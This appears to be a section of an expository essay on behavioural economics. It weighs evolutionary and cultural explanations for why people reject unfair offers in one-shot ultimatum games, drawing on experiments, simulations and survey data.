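People refuse less often in one-shot games than in repeated ones, so they don't follow one rule everywhere. In the 2003 reputation experiment, responders demanded more as soon as proposers could see their records. Fehr and Henrich add evidence from public goods games in which players could punish each other. Players contributed 95% of their money when they stayed in the same group, but only 60–70% when they met new people each time.

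People also notice whether a punishment will work. Fehr and Henrich report that single responders refused offers of 20% about 80% of the time, but that when five responders competed for one such offer, each refused it 15% of the time. Those who expected all the others to refuse, so that the proposer would lose the money, were as likely to refuse as a single responder. In another experiment, people punished and rewarded less as soon as doing so became five times as expensive, before they could have learned from experience.

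These results rule out a habit that ignores the situation, but they don't show that people adjust to it fully. Suppose a responder acts as if the chance of later consequences is 60% when a record exists and 20% when it doesn't. This responder will demand less without a record, as people did in the experiment, but will still refuse some offers that someone certain of playing only once would accept.

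Fehr and Henrich anticipated this reply. After anonymous public goods games, they asked 120 people whether they had believed that they would meet new partners each round and that nobody would learn their identity. Ninety-six percent said yes. This makes widespread disbelief unlikely, but people can believe the instructions and still react as they would in everyday life. Fehr and Henrich rightly complain that people who appeal to such unconscious reactions rarely explain how the reactions work or what evidence would count against this explanation.

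They also asked 172 students whether they would be angrier at being cheated by a long-term partner or by a stranger. About 80% said they would be much angrier at the partner. But someone less angry at a stranger may still be angry enough to refuse a low offer.

### How rare were one-time encounters?

Supporters of the habit explanation often describe early humans as living in small, isolated groups. If these people hardly ever met strangers, they had no need to treat them differently. Fehr and Henrich reply that people needed to recognise any encounter in which another meeting was too unlikely to make cooperation worthwhile, not only those that were certain to be the last. For example, if cooperating is worthwhile only when the chance of another meeting is at least 40%, a person who correctly cheats when the chance is 30% should easily see that cheating is also worthwhile when it is zero.

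Fehr and Henrich then argue that foragers often met people they were unlikely to see again. During a drought in 1952, seven San groups in the Kalahari gathered at a water hole that many of them had not used in living memory. Fehr and Henrich estimate from the distances between San spouses' birthplaces that a person looking for a mate covered an area with about 1,500 inhabitants. Many Australian groups had elaborate rituals for admitting strangers to a camp, and usually killed strangers who did not perform them.

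This is good evidence against the picture of isolated bands. It is weaker evidence of how often people could be confident that a meeting was the last. Counting people instead of encounters also exaggerates the share of encounters that are one-time. A forager who meets 1,400 people once and another 100 people 100 times each has 11,400 encounters, about 88% of them with the second group. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues argue in *Meeting now suggests we will meet again* (2013) that even a chance encounter makes another one more likely, because people tend to stay in the same area.

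The danger posed by strangers is also a better reason to be careful about trusting people than to accept low offers. Mistaking a raider for a friend can be fatal, while turning down a small share of meat usually means losing only the meat. Evolution could therefore have made people wary of strangers without making them reluctant to refuse unfair treatment.

### Other primates in small groups

Many monkeys and apes live in small groups where unrelated animals meet repeatedly. Fehr and Henrich argue that if this were enough to produce strong reciprocity by mistake, other primates should show it too. But chimpanzees accept almost any offer in adapted ultimatum games. Primates in zoos don't start cooperating with strangers either, although they often live in larger groups than they would in the wild.

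But animals can misapply a habit only if they have it, and Fehr and Fischbacher note that decades of research have found little evidence of reciprocal altruism in other animals, even between partners who meet repeatedly. So repeated meetings alone don't produce human behavior. Perhaps language matters, because it lets people hear about refusals they did not see. Fehr and Henrich conclude that the maladaptation account is at least incomplete.

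### When one mistake costs more than the other

Even a well-designed mind might cooperate with someone it will probably never meet again. *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* (Delton, Krasnow and colleagues, 2011) starts from the fact that people can never be certain whether an encounter is one-shot or the start of a longer relationship. Someone who cooperates in a one-shot encounter loses a little once, but someone who defects at the start of a long relationship may lose all its benefits.

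One simulation had 500 agents play prisoner's dilemmas over 10,000 generations. In the examples described in detail, half the pairs played once and half played repeatedly. Each agent received a sometimes misleading clue about which kind of pair it was in. Cooperating cost 1 unit and gave the partner 3. Agents that cooperated played tit for tat, while those that defected did so for the whole relationship.

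In one set of simulations, agents used the clue to classify each encounter as one-shot or repeated, whichever was more likely. At first they always defected in encounters they classified as one-shot, but this tendency could evolve. With moderately clear clues, 16% of the encounters classified as one-shot were actually repeated. When repeated relationships lasted an average of five rounds, agents evolved to cooperate in 87% of the encounters they classified as one-shot. When relationships lasted an average of ten rounds, they cooperated in 96%.

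A short calculation shows why. If the partner is willing to cooperate, cooperating in a one-shot encounter loses 1 unit compared with defecting. In a five-round relationship it earns 10 units, while defecting earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, so cooperating gains 7. With a 16% chance that the relationship is repeated, the average gain from cooperating is

0.16 × 7 − 0.84 × 1 = 0.28 units.

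Delton and colleagues also made the clues clearer, so that agents who thought an encounter was one-shot were wrong only 7% of the time. With ten-round relationships, these agents still cooperated 47% of the time.

This partly answers Fehr and Henrich's survey, because the agents cooperate while believing the encounter is one-shot. However, they are equally likely to cooperate whether the evidence for that belief is weak or overwhelming. In a second set of simulations, the agents could evolve how much evidence they required before defecting. They cooperated in about 60% of one-shot encounters and defected in only 1% of repeated ones. These rates imply that they defected once the chance of a repeated relationship fell below about 8%, so an agent who was almost certain of playing only once would defect.

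The model therefore explains one-shot generosity in the laboratory only if participants are, at some level, less certain than that. Delton and colleagues suggest that participants may weigh an experimenter's assurances against signs that the other players belong to their own community. This is plausible for students at the same university, but less so for people who play strangers online.

The agents' inflexibility also matters, because an agent who wrongly defects can't start cooperating when the partner turns up again. It therefore loses more from the mistake than it might in real life. McNally and Tanner published a comment on flexible strategies and forgiveness in 2011, and Delton and colleagues replied.

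Reasoning similar to that of Delton and colleagues can apply to refusals, which they did not model. Suppose a responder refuses an offer of 2 units, and the refusal would raise each later offer from 2 units to 4 if the two players met again. With a 16% chance of meeting again, the responder earns more on average by refusing if there would be at least seven later rounds, or at least 13 if the chance is 8%. A responder should also accept if today's pie is much larger than later ones are likely to be, which fits the decline in refusals at very high stakes.

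### Refusing when nobody is watching

Commitment theories have to explain private refusals in another way. If proposers rely only on a responder's record, the responder does best to refuse low offers in public and accept them in private. A commitment to refuse in private makes sense only if others can recognise the disposition itself, for instance from the responder's temper, and if the responder can't easily turn it off.

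If refusing unfair offers is a habit from repeated life, people seem to turn it off partly. *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* reports that people refused some unfair offers in private, where reputation could not matter, and refused more in public. But Buskens and colleagues found that refusals almost disappeared when refusing could not hurt the proposer. That is hard to reconcile with anger that ignores consequences, though a person could still be committed to refusing whenever it punishes someone.

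Another possibility is that people bring a general dislike of inequality from other situations. Akdeniz and van Veelen object that most evolutionary models of unselfishness are about prisoner's dilemmas, and that these models produce altruism or perhaps spite, but not inequity aversion. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* explains why for models based on relatedness. In these models, how much a person will give up to help or harm someone depends on how related they are, not on which of them has more money, so the models don't produce someone who is generous when ahead and spiteful when behind.

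A simple dislike of unequal payoffs also cannot explain why people accept lower offers from a computer than from a person. These objections are weaker against the explanation that people have a habit of refusing in order to get better offers, because that habit could easily be limited to dealings with people.

### Competition between groups and the spread of norms

Strong reciprocity needs an evolutionary explanation, because people who give up earnings to punish others end up with less than those who leave the punishing to others. In Gintis's 2000 model, groups sometimes face wars, famines or other disasters that may wipe them out. When a group may not survive, the threat of losing future cooperation no longer deters its selfish members. Groups with more strong reciprocators are more likely to survive, but within each group the reciprocators do worse than the selfish members. These two effects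 can balance, so that both types persist. Fehr and Henrich count this in the model's favour, because many people in experiments reciprocate and many others are purely selfish.

Biologists have usually doubted that competition between groups can maintain altruistic genes, because migration mixes the groups and selfish newcomers do well among altruists. Fehr and Fischbacher think this objection is weaker for culture, because neighbouring groups can keep very different customs. In the models they favour, people copy successful or common behavior, and punishment makes defecting unprofitable. Once nearly everyone cooperates, punishers rarely have to act. If a punisher loses 2 units each time they punish, and one encounter in 100 calls for it, the average loss is only 0.02 units per encounter, which even weak competition between groups can offset.

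Fehr and Fischbacher simulated 64 groups of various sizes to show how much punishment affects cooperation. Without punishment, cooperation broke down in groups of 16 or more. When people could punish defectors, groups of 32 kept a cooperation rate of 40%. When they could also punish those who failed to punish, groups of several hundred reached 70–80%.

The evidence for cultural learning is better than the evidence for competition between groups. Fehr and Fischbacher cite experiments in which advice from earlier players made people punish more in the ultimatum game, and refusals differ greatly between societies. If group conflict shaped the behavior, people should punish more during a conflict. When Fehr and Fischbacher wrote in 2003, experiments had found that people cooperate more during conflicts, but none had found that they punish more.

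These models also fit the ultimatum game less well than they fit public goods games. Punishing people who don't contribute to a common defence can save the group, but refusing a low offer only destroys money, because an equal split makes the group no richer than an unequal one. The models can explain the refusals if people learned to punish norm violations where it benefited the group and still punish them in the laboratory. Strong reciprocity theorists then also rely on a habit from other situations, and they disagree with the other side about whether the habit originally benefited the individual or the group.

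Guala (2012), in *Reciprocity*, describes a related disagreement about punishment. Theorists of "weak" reciprocity emphasise the benefits of long-term cooperation and ways of deterring free-riders that require little sacrifice, while strong reciprocity theorists claim that people will pay to punish even in one-shot games. Responders in the ultimatum game can punish an unfair offer only by giving up their own share, so their frequent refusals don't show that people would make such a sacrifice to punish others elsewhere.

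### Do people who refuse also behave fairly?

In *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity* (2012), Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues reported that people who refused low offers were not fairer in other games. They should have been fairer if a single preference for fairness leads strong reciprocators both to reward and to punish. Yamagishi and colleagues concluded that refusals cannot be evidence of a motive to do both.

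Supporters of strong reciprocity can reply that some people may reward while others punish. This would be compatible with the claim that both behaviors exist, but not with the idea that one type of person does both. Supporters can also object that some games, such as the dictator game, don't measure reciprocity. The dictator has received nothing from the other player, so a strong reciprocator in that role has no kindness to repay.

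A later study, *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment* (Yamagishi, Li and colleagues, 2017), found that the average combines two kinds of people. In the study, 453 adults from the Tokyo suburbs played the ultimatum game and several others, including one in which they could pay to punish a dictator who had been unfair to someone else. The researchers also combined behavior in seven games without punishment into a score for how generous and cooperative each person was, with an average of zero. The table divides people by whether they refused any offer of a third or less and whether they paid to punish an unfair dictator. The score for those who did neither is calculated from the other published figures.

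| | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Refused low offers and punished dictators | 144 | 0.35 |
| Only refused low offers | 119 | −0.33 |
| Only punished dictators | 61 | 0.53 |
| Did neither | 129 | −0.29 |

People who refused low offers scored about the same on cooperation as those who accepted them (0.04 against −0.03). But among the refusers, those who also punished unfair dictators were much more cooperative than those who did not. Yamagishi and colleagues call the refusers who did not punish dictators "spiteful punishers". They suggest that such people see a low offer as an attempt to give them a lower status, and refuse it to avoid looking weak.

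The label may be too harsh, because these people scored almost the same as those who punished nobody. Refusing low offers was therefore not a sign of unusual selfishness. Once we know whether someone punished dictators, we learn little more about how cooperative they were from whether they refused low offers.

The study also gives some support to strong reciprocity. Of the people who refused low offers, 55% paid to punish someone who had been unfair to a stranger, compared with 32% of those who accepted all the offers. Refusing low offers and punishing on behalf of others are therefore related, even if many people do only one of them.

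Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016), in *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, tested people who had been extraordinarily altruistic outside the laboratory and found that they refused unfair offers no more often than a comparison group did. People who rated themselves as more altruistic did refuse more often, but the extraordinary altruists' self-ratings were no higher than the comparison group's. Refusal may be more closely related to how people see themselves than to how much they help.

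### Where the predictions differ

Each explanation makes at least one prediction that could count against it.

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed habit | Reputation makes no difference to refusals | Wrong: responders demand more when proposers see their records |
| Caution about whether the game is really one-shot | Refusals disappear as people become certain | Not tested by the belief survey, which followed public goods games |
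| Commitment | People can recognise who will refuse, and refusals depend on who made the offer | Some support for both |
| Strong reciprocity as a single motive | People who refuse also reward kindness and punish for others | Mixed: many punish for others, but on average they are no more cooperative |
| Cultural competition between groups | Group conflict increases punishment | No supporting evidence by 2003 |

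Henrich and colleagues found in 2010 that people in larger communities were more willing to punish low offers. If the habit of refusing came from life in small communities, one might expect it to be strongest there, so this result fits learned norms better than a universal habit of protecting one's reputation. However, people in small communities may also avoid refusing because making enemies is too risky.

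A learned habit should weaken once people find that refusing brings them nothing. In experiments with a new opponent each round, refusals of low offers don't decline. But ten rounds may not be enough to unlearn a lifelong habit, and an evolved tendency might not change with practice at all.

A more direct test would vary how certain responders are that they are playing only once. Some could play with people at their own university and others with people in a distant country, and each responder could estimate the chance of ever meeting the other player or being identified. If responders refuse because they might be wrong about playing only once, refusals should approach zero among those who are almost certain. If refusals come from strong reciprocity, many of these people should still refuse.
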